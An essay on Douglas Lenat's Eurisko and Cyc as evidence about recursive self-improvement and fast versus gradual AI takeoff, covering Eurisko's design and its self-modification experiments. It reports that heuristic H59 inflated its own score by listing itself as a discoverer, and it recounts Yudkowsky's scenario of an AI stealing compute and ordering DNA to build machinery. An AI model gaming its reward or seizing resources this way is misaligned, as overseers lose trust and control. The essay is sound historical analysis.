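# Eurisko and Cyc as evidence about recursive self-improvement and AI takeoff

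## The question, the two programs and the terms

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat created Eurisko and Cyc, two artificial intelligence projects. Eurisko, which he developed at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for making revisions. It improved itself for a while and then stopped finding changes that helped. Lenat came to think that the program had too little knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a formal language that a computer could reason with. He worked on Cyc for most of the next forty years.

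Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson later used both projects as evidence in a debate about how AI will develop. They argued in blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Eurisko stalled because it lacked deep insight, and that an AI with enough insight could improve itself very fast. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, found Lenat's own explanation plausible. On that view, a system's knowledge matters more than the cleverness of its design, and Hanson expected minds to improve gradually, through many small gains. Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had since wasted his life on Cyc. Hanson replied that anyone who rated Eurisko so highly should take seriously the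 lesson Lenat drew from it.

Two people who knew the same history used it to support opposite forecasts. One of them may have misread it, or the history may fit both views about equally well, in which case it is weak evidence for either.

### The programs

The history begins with AM, a program Lenat used in the mid-1970s to search for interesting mathematical concepts. AM relied on many heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest what to try or judge what has been found, without guaranteeing success. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed AM's limit to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the new fields it opened up.

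With Eurisko, Lenat tried to remove that limit by making heuristics another subject for the program to explore. *EURISKO* (Lenat 1983) reported results in eight fields, including the design of fleets for a war game, the design of three-dimensional microchips, and heuristics themselves.

With Cyc, Lenat's group planned to reverse the order of work and supply the knowledge first, until a program had enough to ask good questions, read, and learn the rest on its own.

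### The intelligence explosion and the terms that grew around it

The idea that machines might design better machines is older than AM. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, argued for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

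In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) made the argument more concrete. He imagined engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They then build one that matches a baby, at many times the expense, and one that matches the baby Newton, for a small percentage more. They educate this last machine, teach it how it is made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" he meant progress far faster than any science had yet seen. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely.

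Good's conclusion does not follow merely from each machine being able to design a better one. If each generation improves less than the last, the total improvement can stay small even if the series never ends. Good's argument also starts from a machine that already designs better than any human, and Eurisko was never close to that, so its failure to keep improving barely affects the argument. Eurisko is relevant to the earlier stage, in which a weak system tries to improve itself.

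Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves the parts of itself that make improvements. Yudkowsky, in his debate with Hanson, gave the example of memory. For a sufficiently capable AI, writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories looks like any other programming task. But if the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and use the better memory in its next task. An AI that writes a better chess program gets no such benefit. Eurisko partly met the definition. It revised heuristics that it used for making heuristics, but Lenat reported that its attempts to modify its own control code, which governed what it worked on and in what order, had always resulted in bugs. A seed AI, a term that the wiki of the forum LessWrong credits to Yudkowsky, is a program whose makers intend it to progress from modest beginnings to beyond human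 level through recursive self-improvement.

Whether the process carries on depends on how many further improvements one improvement brings, on average. Yudkowsky calls this number k, a letter he took from nuclear physics, where it measures how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. His example is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and speeds them up along the way. Suppose that it runs on itself and becomes 20% faster, and that the time saved lets it find a fifth as much improvement again, and so on. (He grants that this simple proportion is unrealistic.) The total gain is

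0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25

and the compiler never gets more than 25% faster than it was at the start. In this model the gains have a finite sum whenever k is below 1, and no limit when k is 1 or more. A small difference in k near that threshold has large effects. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalled the first nuclear pile, at Chicago in 1942, where k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the operators shut it down. In these terms Eurisko was a process with k below 1. That is a description of its plateau, the point after which it made no further useful changes to itself. It does not explain why k was low.

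Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability. Takeoffs can differ in speed and in locality, meaning how many actors share in the gains, and a takeoff can be fast without being local. For example, Hanson modelled an economy in which software copies of human brains do skilled work. According to Yudkowsky's summary, he concluded that the world economy would double over a period on the order of months. That is faster than any growth in economic history, but the growth would be spread across the whole economy, with no single machine ahead of the rest.

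FOOM is Yudkowsky's word for a takeoff that is both fast and local. "Fast" means that it takes weeks or hours, not years or decades, and "local" means that one system pulls far ahead of everything else. In his illustration, an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals a lot of computing power. By the time those gains run out, it can predict how proteins fold. It then e-mails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within seventy-two hours, and uses the proteins that come back to build molecular machinery and faster processors. Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that most critics of this scenario objected to the speed, whereas Hanson objected to the locality.

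A system's content is what it knows, including facts, rules, learned skills and concepts. Its architecture is the general design by which it represents knowledge, learns and reasons, whatever it knows. In 1984, the journalist George Johnson described Eurisko's record for the energy gun, an item in the war game, as a sort of box with named fields called "slots". One slot held the information that an energy gun is both an offensive and a defensive weapon. That fact is content, while the scheme of boxes and slots and the procedure that picks the next task are part of the architecture.

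Eurisko's heuristics are harder to classify. A heuristic is a piece of know-how, and therefore content, but Eurisko's heuristics also did the learning, so a change to one was a small change in how the program learned. Yudkowsky's notion of insight raises a similar difficulty. He defines an insight as knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics, because it captures something about the structure of the search space. By that definition, insight is a kind of content. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how lumpy useful knowledge is. Hanson thought that tools become effective through thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users accumulates, and he thought of minds in much the same way.

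Yudkowsky also put great weight on architecture, meaning the algorithms that turn stored statements into something a mind can use. Good had seen a version of this problem. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine of the 1960s could already store that many without much difficulty. But human recall seemed almost magical to him, and he doubted that a machine could match it without a great many parts working at once.

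### Diagnosis, remedy and forecast

Arguments from Eurisko tend to conflate three claims: a diagnosis of why the program stopped, a remedy that would have kept it going, and a forecast of how fast and how local takeoff will be. Each step from one claim to the next needs its own premise, which is often unstated.

The diagnosis is disputed. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, and Lenat came to blame a lack of knowledge. In 1983, when he still wrote of Eurisko as a success in progress, Lenat instead emphasized representation. He had concluded that even more than new heuristics, a program of this kind needs a way of writing down its concepts so that small changes to them usually yield something meaningful.

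Lenat later concluded that Eurisko stopped improving because it knew too little. Even if he was right, Cyc's approach of entering knowledge by hand may have been the wrong response. Eurisko might have acquired the knowledge from reading or experiment if it had had a better method of learning, which would have required a change of architecture.

The importance of content does not by itself imply a slow or shared takeoff. Hanson inferred that if architecture is overrated, "architecture-based fooms" become less plausible, but this leaves open a fast takeoff based on content. Lenat's plan included a threshold at which the system would know enough to read and learn without help. Past that point it might get through a library in days, and a fast takeoff could follow. Predicting a slow takeoff therefore requires a further assumption, that useful knowledge comes slowly even to a machine that reads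 well, perhaps because much of it has to come from experiment and practice. A shared takeoff requires that knowledge pass easily between systems. Hanson did hold something like this second assumption, since he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own representations.

Yudkowsky's diagnosis does not imply his forecast either. Someone could agree with him that self-improvement has to wait for insight, but expect the insights to arrive in hundreds of modest pieces from hundreds of laboratories. That person would make a forecast close to Hanson's.

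### How a single plateau can count as evidence

One case can be evidence even when there is nothing to compare it with. It favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely, and it does so to the degree that it was more likely on that hypothesis than on the other. Bayes' theorem states the rule in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

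The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Good insisted in his 1965 paper that in every practical inference a rational person considers both the initial probabilities and the likelihoods, which he also called "weights of evidence". He noted that most statisticians still disagreed.

The insight hypothesis is that self-improving programs stall until they have deep insight into the problems they search, and the content hypothesis is that they stall until they know a great deal. All the numbers in this example are invented. If a program like Eurisko had a 95% chance of reaching a plateau under the insight hypothesis and a 90% chance under the content hypothesis, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Seeing a plateau would then move a reader who began at even odds from 50% to 51.4% in favour of the insight hypothesis, and one who began at 20% to 20.9%, which is too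 little to justify changing sides.

The near-equality is also invented, but it has some basis in what the parties wrote, because both Yudkowsky's and Lenat's accounts give reason to expect a plateau. Yudkowsky said Eurisko's halt should not be too surprising, since the program began nowhere near human intelligence and made its changes either blindly or by simple rules. He compared a newly built AI to a baby, which would stall almost at once if it had to improve itself without help. Lenat thought programs learn slowly because they know so little, and by his standard Eurisko knew very little.

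The plateau does count heavily against a third hypothesis, that the ability to rewrite its own heuristics is all a program needs to keep improving. The table adds this hypothesis, again with invented numbers.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a plateau | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight is needed | 35% | 95% | 49.1% |
| A large store of content is needed | 35% | 90% | 46.5% |
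| Rewriting heuristics is enough | 30% | 10% | 4.4% |

The hypothesis that rewriting is enough loses almost all its probability, which is split between the other two. Supporters of either one can truthfully say that Eurisko made their view more probable, but the odds between those two have hardly changed.

Both sides also worked out what their views predict after they knew the outcome, and it is easy to give one's own hypothesis a high likelihood in hindsight. Lenat saw this problem when he used a list of criteria to explain the successes and failures of AM and Eurisko. He called the argument "admittedly circular" because he had drawn the criteria from those same programs, and he said that only further work with Eurisko could test them.

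A more detailed description of the plateau might separate the insight and content hypotheses, which the plateau alone cannot do. For instance, it could matter whether Eurisko's late heuristics were broken or were sound but trivial. A better test would be to give a stalled program a vast store of knowledge, leave its design alone, and see whether it starts to improve again. If that outcome had a 60% chance under the content hypothesis and a 10% chance under the insight hypothesis (these numbers are also invented), a success would take a reader from even odds to about 86% for content. Yudkowsky's forecast can be tested differently. He argued that a process which feeds back on itself in this way should either flatline or FOOM, with only an extremely narrow range of conditions in between. A program that went on improving itself at a moderate and steady pace for years would therefore count against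 him in a way that Eurisko's plateau does not.

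## Eurisko in the early 1980s: a program that rewrote its own heuristics

Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976, after AM's run of discoveries had slowed. He had written AM's 243 heuristics by hand, and they suited the sets it started from better than the numbers it later discovered. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), Lenat argued that a program could look for new heuristics the same way it looks for mathematical concepts. He added that a field will eventually outgrow its representation as well as its heuristics, and that heuristics can guide the search for a better representation.

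He expected the work to go in cycles. With fixed heuristics, useful discoveries would become rarer, so the program would pause to look for better heuristics before going back to the field. After enough of these cycles, new heuristics would also become hard to find, and the program would have to look for a new representation.

### How Eurisko stored a heuristic

Eurisko stored its knowledge in "units", records made up of slots. It had units for numbers, weapons, heuristics and its users. In Lenat's first attempts, each heuristic had just two main slots, If and Then, each holding a block of Lisp code that was often more than a page long. When Eurisko altered a block, the result was almost always useless, so Lenat broke the blocks into smaller pieces. For example, many heuristics printed a message as their last step, and he moved the code for this into a new slot named ThenFinallyPrint. Lenat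 reported that the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and that changes to these small pieces produced valuable heuristics much more often.

Eurisko was built on RLL ("representation language language"), which Lenat wrote with Russ Greiner and Greg Harris. In RLL, every kind of slot had its own unit, which recorded what could go in the slot and how to compute a missing value from other slots. Eurisko could therefore define a new kind of slot while running without breaking its old heuristics.

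With the right slots, Eurisko could express a whole heuristic in one word. AM had defined prime numbers using divisors and later found interesting conjectures linking the two. Eurisko detected the same pattern in several other concepts. It then added one word to one slot to record that a new concept is likely to have interesting links with whatever the program made it from.

Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, printed the record of a heuristic called Generalize-rare-predicate. A predicate is a test that returns true or false. These are its main slots, slightly reworded:

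| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| English statement | If a predicate is rarely true, create generalizations of it |
| If just finished a task dealing with | A predicate P |
| If truly relevant | P returns true less than 5% as often as the average predicate |
| If resources available | At least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 cells of memory |
| Then add task to agenda | Find generalizations of P |
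| Then conjecture | P is less interesting than expected; its generalizations may be better, its specializations very bad |
| Then modify slots | Lower the worth of P by 10% and of its specializations by 50%; raise that of its generalizations by 20% |
| Worth | 600 (on a scale from 0 to 1,000) |
| Origin | Specialization of another heuristic, Modify-predicate; 1 June 1978 |
| History | 1 good and 1 bad example; 3 good conjectures and 1 bad; 9.4 seconds on average |

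The good example in its history is set equality. Two sets picked at random are rarely equal, so the heuristic applies. One way to test for equality is to take an element of the first set, check that the second set has it too, remove it from both, and repeat until the sets are empty. AM dropped the check and removed one element from each set at every step. The new test returns true whenever the two sets run out together, which means they have the same number of elements. This led AM to the concept of number.

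### The main loop

Eurisko ran three nested loops. The outer loop picked a topic, such as number theory or games, and stayed with it for anything from minutes to, rarely, days of processor time. Each topic had an agenda of tasks, and each task had a rating based on the reasons for doing it. The middle loop took the task with the highest rating. The inner loop collected the heuristics attached to the task's concept, or to more general versions of that concept. It ran those whose conditions were met, stopping when time ran out or no heuristics were left. A post-mortem then recorded how long the task had taken and its results. A task that failed usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

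The loop worked the same way when the concept was a heuristic. A task could be to find generalizations of multiplication or of the heuristic Generalize-rare-predicate, and in both cases the program looked up a unit and changed its slots. Lenat had deliberately avoided a separate class of "metarules" for working on rules, but Eurisko later created such a category and kept it, because a heuristic took much longer to run on other heuristics than on ordinary concepts. Testing a new heuristic could require creating and testing a dozen concepts.

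### Heuristics applied to themselves

Lenat did not trace any later edits to Generalize-rare-predicate, but in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) he described how another heuristic, R26, changed its own conditions. R26 compares two slots of a concept that hold the same kind of value. If the slot that usually matters less is more interesting in a particular case, R26 makes a variant of the concept in which that slot's value moves into the other slot. Eurisko ran R26 on R26, comparing its If-Enough-Time slot with its If-Potentially-Relevant slot. Time conditions are usually minor, but they mattered for R26 because it was slow and generated a great deal of work. Eurisko made a copy, R26′, which counted as potentially relevant only when there was plenty of processor time. The copy gained worth while the original lost it, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

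A second case comes with figures. Lenat described a heuristic, H13, for dealing with anything that is only occasionally useful: try making more specialized versions of it. H13 was itself only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied it to itself. Lenat then restarted the program from scratch, but kept the four new heuristics that Eurisko had rated most highly. (The totals are added here.)

| Versions of H13 that the program produced | First run | Second run |
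|---|---|---|
| Potentially more useful than H13 | 2 | 2 |
| Seemed more specialized but were not | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often and did the same thing | 180 | 9 |
| Too narrow ever to apply | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 298 | 39 |

The first run took 500 tasks and 34 minutes of processor time, and the second took 75 tasks and 9 minutes. Eurisko's own heuristics had made its search for heuristics several times faster, which is recursive self-improvement in a plain sense. But all of the gain came from avoiding useless work. The program found two promising heuristics in each run, and Lenat said that the only way to block the four harmful ones was to add more heuristics by hand.

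The 180 redundant versions fit a pattern Lenat had already seen in AM. With the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe, he had arranged AM's 243 heuristics from the most general to the most specific, and a specialized heuristic was usually no more powerful than the more general one above it. They reduced the set to fewer than fifty. Lenat called this a severe blow to the hope of making new heuristics by specialization, although he thought it mattered less once one judged heuristics on several measures at once.

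One of the four heuristics that Lenat kept came from a failure. Eurisko had generalized H13 by deleting half of one of its conditions, and the mutant flooded the agenda with new tasks. Another heuristic detected the sudden pile of unexamined concepts. Eurisko then destroyed the mutant and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented it. The one Lenat kept was a warning never to replace the word "and" when editing the conditions of a heuristic.

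### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known result came from a science-fiction war game, Traveller. Its *Trillion Credit Squadron* rules gave each player a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of warships. More than a hundred pages of rules covered costs and trade-offs, such as heavier armour making a ship less agile. A ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could have up to 100 different ships, so nobody could search all the possibilities. The battles left little room for tactics, and the better-designed fleet usually won.

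Lenat typed in 146 units for weapons, types of damage and other parts of the game. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. Most human players designed similar fleets, and the game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that this was the best possible design.

Eurisko altered the fleet, threw out illegal designs and fought simulated battles that each took 2 to 30 minutes. After a battle it compared the two fleets and wrote several candidate rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one passed, it designed fleets that obeyed one rule and broke the others, and fought again. At first it altered the fleet at random, but it soon used the rules it had learned to choose the changes.

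The most general of these rules was to choose a nearly extreme solution. According to Lenat, the final fleet had 96 of a permitted 100 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles. Other features came from accidents. In one simulated battle, the losing side's last survivor was a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it, and Eurisko turned this into a rule to include one such ship. It then looked for a ship that could destroy an enemy's lifeboat and added that too.

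The tournament was held in San Mateo, California, over the Fourth of July weekend of 1981, with six knockout rounds. Lenat had never played the game. In a typical battle, Eurisko's side lost about 15 of its 96 ships in the first exchange of fire, and the enemy lost 5 of its 20. After four exchanges, Eurisko's side had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1. The first opponent resigned after one exchange and the second before firing a shot. The opponent in the final had a fleet more like Eurisko's. Lenat pointed out to him that, if the battle went badly, Eurisko's side could leave only the unhittable ship in the front line, repair all the others and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

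The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and, among other things, banned repairs during battle. This made many of Eurisko's specific designs illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still applied. Eurisko produced a nearly opposite fleet, made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour. One design fired on itself and sank when damaged, so it would not slow down the rest of the fleet. Lenat reported that this fleet won as well.

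These were discoveries about the rule book. For example, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit left enough people to run the ship. Lenat readily described such finds as loopholes and thought few of them would apply to real navies. He suggested that the program's lack of common sense about what a fleet should look like had helped it.

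This report relies on Lenat's own papers for both victories. He referred readers to Wiseman's report in a magazine for Traveller players for the full 1981 design. Lenat's two accounts of the 1981 fleet differ slightly. In 1982 he wrote that it had 93 ships out of a possible 95 and took about 500 hours of computing time, but in 1983 he gave 96 ships out of 100 and 1,300 hours. The extra hours may include preparation for the second tournament, but that would not explain the different number of ships.

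### How much was Lenat's work

Lenat let the program run overnight, on one or more machines, and went through the results every morning. He deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He split the credit for the win "about 60/40%" in his own favor, and added that neither he nor the program could have won alone. He wrote that the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, while he recognized the importance of the rest and caught faulty rules that would have wasted a great deal of time.

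Fighters in Traveller normally travel to battle aboard a larger carrier. Eurisko came up with fighters that carried just enough equipment to get there by themselves, which they then jettisoned. The trick was powerful, but Lenat admitted that the program had found it more or less by accident and had not fully recognized its value.

The 60/40 split covers only the tournament win. It excludes the years Lenat spent dividing heuristics into slots, without which the program could hardly have improved them at all. We also can't infer from it how Eurisko would have done without supervision, because Lenat did not report a comparison run without the morning reviews. His pruning directly affected the process of self-improvement, since any bad heuristic he removed could no longer produce more bad heuristics.

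### Circuits and the other domains

Lenat thought the war game and the design of three-dimensional microchips suited Eurisko best. Both were new fields with few human experts, and a computer could simulate the results. He worked on the chips with James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, and Bert Sutherland. Eurisko put together small regions of material, worked out what the resulting device would compute, and rated it by criteria such as size, speed and power use. It soon rediscovered standard components such as the silicon diode. Lenat was not very surprised, because he had chosen the vocabulary carefully and these components were very short "sentences" in it.

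Gibbons decided that the program was working at too low a level, so the group had it work with paths of conduction instead. A heuristic that favoured symmetry then led to a tiny device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at once. The group used it as the building block of its chip designs. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much computing as the fleet designs had.

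Eurisko also found a remarkably compact memory cell. It had deleted part of a test that kept it within the edges of its design grid, and from then on it treated the left and right edges as neighbours. The cell works if it is built on a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist. Lenat conceded that it might have little commercial future. It is unclear whether anyone manufactured one of Eurisko's designs. Lenat illustrated one of the program's heuristics with an inverter that was the first chip of this kind to be made, but he cited a 1980 paper by Gibbons and a colleague for the chip and did not say that Eurisko had designed it.

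In mathematics, Eurisko repeated many of AM's results. Lenat reported that it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and that 200 of them proved interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot. One heuristic was that if you will need a function's inverse even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. But Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that great mathematicians had left little to find there, or that he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

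The program also studied Lisp, the language it was written in. It had units for about 200 common Lisp functions and about half of its own functions. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko conjectured, correctly, that any pair that passes EQ also passes EQUAL, and its experiments with the two tests exposed a small bug in the Lisp system that made EQUAL too slow. It then went through its own code and swapped one test for the other. Most of the swaps were useless or caused errors, but a few were improvements.

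Lenat gave less detail about the remaining fields. In simulated evolution, heuristics came to encode which mutations go well together, such as thicker fur and smaller ears. Lenat wrote that the animals improved quickly with this guidance and hardly at all with random mutation, but he gave no numbers. In the board game Go, Eurisko adapted general strategies that Lenat had taken from chess and bridge, but it never played very well.

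### What Eurisko could change about itself

Eurisko modified its heuristics, including the ones that edited other heuristics, and part of its representation. When the Parts slot for circuits held dozens of entries, for example, Eurisko split it into separate slots for gates, doped regions and so on. On average it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, but it remained tied to the basic scheme of units and slots.

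Eurisko could in principle change its own control code, because Lenat had described the main loop in units as well. Its attempts to rewrite the loop failed, so the loop stayed as people had written it. Lenat blamed the failures on Eurisko's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Eurisko had more freedom within a task, where it could choose the order in which to check the parts of each heuristic, and it occasionally put together a new procedure for checking them.

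Humans also designed the scoring scheme, although the scores changed constantly. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, reached a worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared. Heuristics could alter any safeguard in the program's code, so Lenat's group eventually blocked them from changing a small part of it.

People supplied the models of each field too, such as the rules of Traveller and the behaviour of semiconductors. Lenat saw that this limited what Eurisko could discover. For example, a program experimenting in a simulation of Newtonian physics may find Newton's laws but will never discover relativity.

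### The plateau in the published record

In the papers of 1982 and 1983, Lenat mentioned several places where Eurisko got stuck, but he did not report that the program as a whole had come to a halt. He expected the project to continue and was already looking forward to the 1983 tournament. In one run the program gradually ran out of things to try in Traveller and, after some days, merged that topic back into games in general. In very long runs it tended to fall into infinite loops, for example when a mutant heuristic kept recreating the conditions that triggered it. Much of the group's work at the time went into detecting and breaking these loops. Lenat also warned that the program would eventually "thrash", working hard to no effect, unless its set of slots could keep growing.

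These observations do not measure a plateau. Lenat did not report how the number of useful heuristics changed over time, when the last one appeared, or whether late heuristics were worse than early ones. The results in mathematics average about one valuable heuristic every 45 hours, but he did not say whether most came early. The claim that Eurisko improved itself for a while and then stopped therefore rests on later accounts, which soon differed about the reasons.

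The two runs of H13 come closest to measuring the feedback factor k, but they cover only one round of improvement. To estimate k, Lenat would have had to keep the best heuristics from the second run, start a third, and see whether it improved on the second as much as the second had improved on the first.

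## The dispute of 1983–1987 over why the programs worked and then stalled

Lenat designed Eurisko around a theory of why AM had worked and then stalled. He changed that theory over the years, and other researchers disputed it. Most of the argument was about AM, but it also applies to Eurisko's plateau, because we can't explain why small changes to a program's concepts stopped producing useful results without first explaining why they had worked.

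Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), presented mathematical discovery as heuristic search. On that account, the program's power came from its heuristics, and it slowed down because it could not make new ones.

### Ritchie and Hanna's critique

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM to illustrate a wider fault in AI research. They argued that people built large, impressive-looking programs without always saying clearly what theory the programs embodied, which left later researchers no stable base to build on. They called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance.

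Ritchie and Hanna's introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted in a collection on the foundations of AI, describes how the fault arises. Researchers used to write a complex program, print one or two impressive results and publish papers announcing this. Later they began to add a statement of the principles behind the program. Ritchie and Hanna saw a new danger that the stated principles might not match the code, and they said some authors played down the mismatch or even hid it. The program would still make the principles seem credible, so nobody would examine them in any other way.

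Suppose that a thesis on AM describes a general method for finding concepts, but the program reaches the concept of number through a narrow routine that happens to suit lists. The printout would look the same as if the program had used the general method, but much of the credit for finding numbers would belong to the programmer, and the success would be little evidence for the general method.

### What Lenat and Brown conceded

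Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They had presented a five-page version of the reply at a conference in 1983, so their main argument was older than the printed critique.

They still attributed AM's power to its large body of heuristics. But they conceded that teaching a program to discover heuristics was much harder than they had first realized, and that they had only just had some success. The difficulty had also helped them understand why AM succeeded, and led them to ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts that AI programs discover. The answer also affects who deserves credit for a discovery, since a person who recognizes a string of symbols as a number has supplied part of its meaning.

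In his 1983 paper on Eurisko, Lenat redescribed AM as an automatic programming system that worked by modifying short pieces of Lisp code. He now thought these modifications had produced so many good mathematical concepts only because Lisp and mathematics are deeply related, an advantage AM had by luck.

He also played down AM's best-known result, its discovery of arithmetic. AM began with the notion of a bag, a collection that can hold the same item more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic because the inputs to 2 + 2 are two 2s, and a set would keep only one. Because Lenat had given AM bags at the start, he thought the discovery had little significance.

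### From equal lists to numbers

AM's route to the concept of number shows what Lenat and Brown meant by closeness between Lisp and mathematics. Lenat gave AM a short definition of equality for lists. In words, it goes roughly like this: if either list is empty, they are equal only if both are. Otherwise, they are equal if

- (a) their first elements are equal, and
- (b) the rest of one list is equal to the rest of the other, by this same test.

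The definition is recursive, meaning it calls itself on shorter and shorter lists. Deleting clause (a) changed AM's test for equality into a test for equal length. Without that clause, (cat dog) and (sun moon) pass, but (cat dog) and (sun) fail because one list runs out before the other.

The table adds two other small edits, worked out by hand.

| Edit to the definition | What the new test detects |
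|---|---|
| None | The same elements in the same order |
| Delete (a) | The same length |
| Delete (b) | The same first element, or two empty lists |
| Change "and" to "or" between (a) and (b) | The same length, or a matching element in at least one position |

The last test is odd, but it still runs and sorts pairs of lists into two groups. Every edit gives a new relation between lists, and deleting (a) gives one of the most important relations in mathematics.

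AM was not yet at numbers, because a test for equal length is not the same thing as an object called "three". To get there, AM used a procedure called CANONIZE. It takes a strict test and a looser one and looks for a function f such that

loose(x, y) is true exactly when strict(f(x), f(y)) is true.

The strict test here is equality, and the loose one is equal length. AM replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, T, so (cat dog) and (sun moon) both became (T T), and any list of three things became (T T T). The resulting lists differed only in length, and Lenat named this class "Numbers". Another heuristic then restricted existing operations to the new class, which led to arithmetic. For example, joining lists became addition, since joining (T T) to (T T T) gives five Ts.

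Ken Haase, who was building a discovery program called Cyrano at MIT, examined this step closely and concluded that CANONIZE was less general than Lenat's thesis claimed. The thesis described it as working on any suitable pair of tests, but he said it recognized only a handful of simple changes to lists, such as reordering, adding or deleting elements. AM used CANONIZE once, to get from bags to numbers, and all its more significant discoveries came after that.

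Ritchie and Hanna warned about this kind of mismatch, and it came at the most important point in AM's run. A procedure that works on lists and is used only once is weak evidence for a general ability to invent concepts, though the mismatch does not prove that Lenat wrote CANONIZE to reach numbers.

Other evidence favours Lenat. Haase wrote the first version of Cyrano almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko, and it duplicated about half of AM's reported performance. The published accounts must therefore have included a good part of what made AM work. Haase called Ritchie and Hanna's criticisms careful and well thought out, but suggested they might reflect a difference in temperament between theorists and experimenters. He admitted that people in his field used words like "concept" loosely, but defended this as a way to describe what a program does without settling how it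 does it.

### Why the same edits ruined heuristics

The same kinds of edits had almost always failed on Eurisko's early heuristics, which were long blocks of Lisp. Lenat compared large programs to thousands of pieces in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", where a random disturbance is likely to cause an error.

Eurisko itself found one reason for this while studying Lisp functions. It tried to generalize them by removing conditions joined by AND, which often caused errors. In Lisp, AND sometimes joins conditions that can be tested independently, and sometimes it means "do these in sequence". For example, a function might check that a record exists and then read a value from it. Without the check, it tries to read a record that may not be there. Eurisko wrote a heuristic stating that removing a condition is likely to work only if the conditions are independent. The two clauses of list equality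 are independent, so AM could safely delete either.

Length adds to the problem. In a definition with two clauses, each clause carries about half the meaning, so changing one produces a new idea. A page of code also has to look up records, create new ones and keep track of time, and a random edit will often alter one of these routine steps. The edited program then fails without having tested any new idea about how to make discoveries.

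Lenat compared his remedy, dividing heuristics into slots, to John McCarthy's work on Lisp. McCarthy had built ties to the foundations of mathematics into the language, and Lenat wanted his slots to have similar ties to the subject of heuristics.

For the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts, for example, Eurisko had information that any entry would be a series of calls that create and fill in new units, would probably copy from an existing unit with some changes, and should take about ten seconds per unit. With this information, Eurisko could make meaningful changes almost every time, which it could hardly ever do with a large block of code it had no information about.

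The language also had to remove ambiguities that people hardly notice. Lenat listed six possible meanings of the entry "Size(Ships) = Large", including that every ship is large, that a ship is large unless stated otherwise, that there are many ships, and that the records describing ships use a lot of memory. If a program changed "Large" to "Small", it would be unclear which fact had changed. Lenat gave the different meanings separate units and slots.

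Some edits still failed. One heuristic, H12, had a quick check for whether it might be relevant to a task, followed by a stricter check. Eurisko replaced AND with OR in the quick check. The new version passed that check much more often, but it was relevant no more often and was not noticeably faster. Eurisko deleted it and wrote rules against repeating the mistake, as it had after the runaway version of H13. Because the bad edit was in a labelled slot, the rules could specify where such an edit was dangerous.

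Lenat's rough estimate for mathematics was that Eurisko spent about half its time repeating AM's theorems or defining useful objects and operations, about a quarter generating "awful concepts", and the rest trying to produce new heuristics and slots. He thought this success rate was slightly better than AM's. The figures do not show how much the slots helped, because they are shares of time rather than counts of edits, and because Eurisko also had different heuristics from AM.

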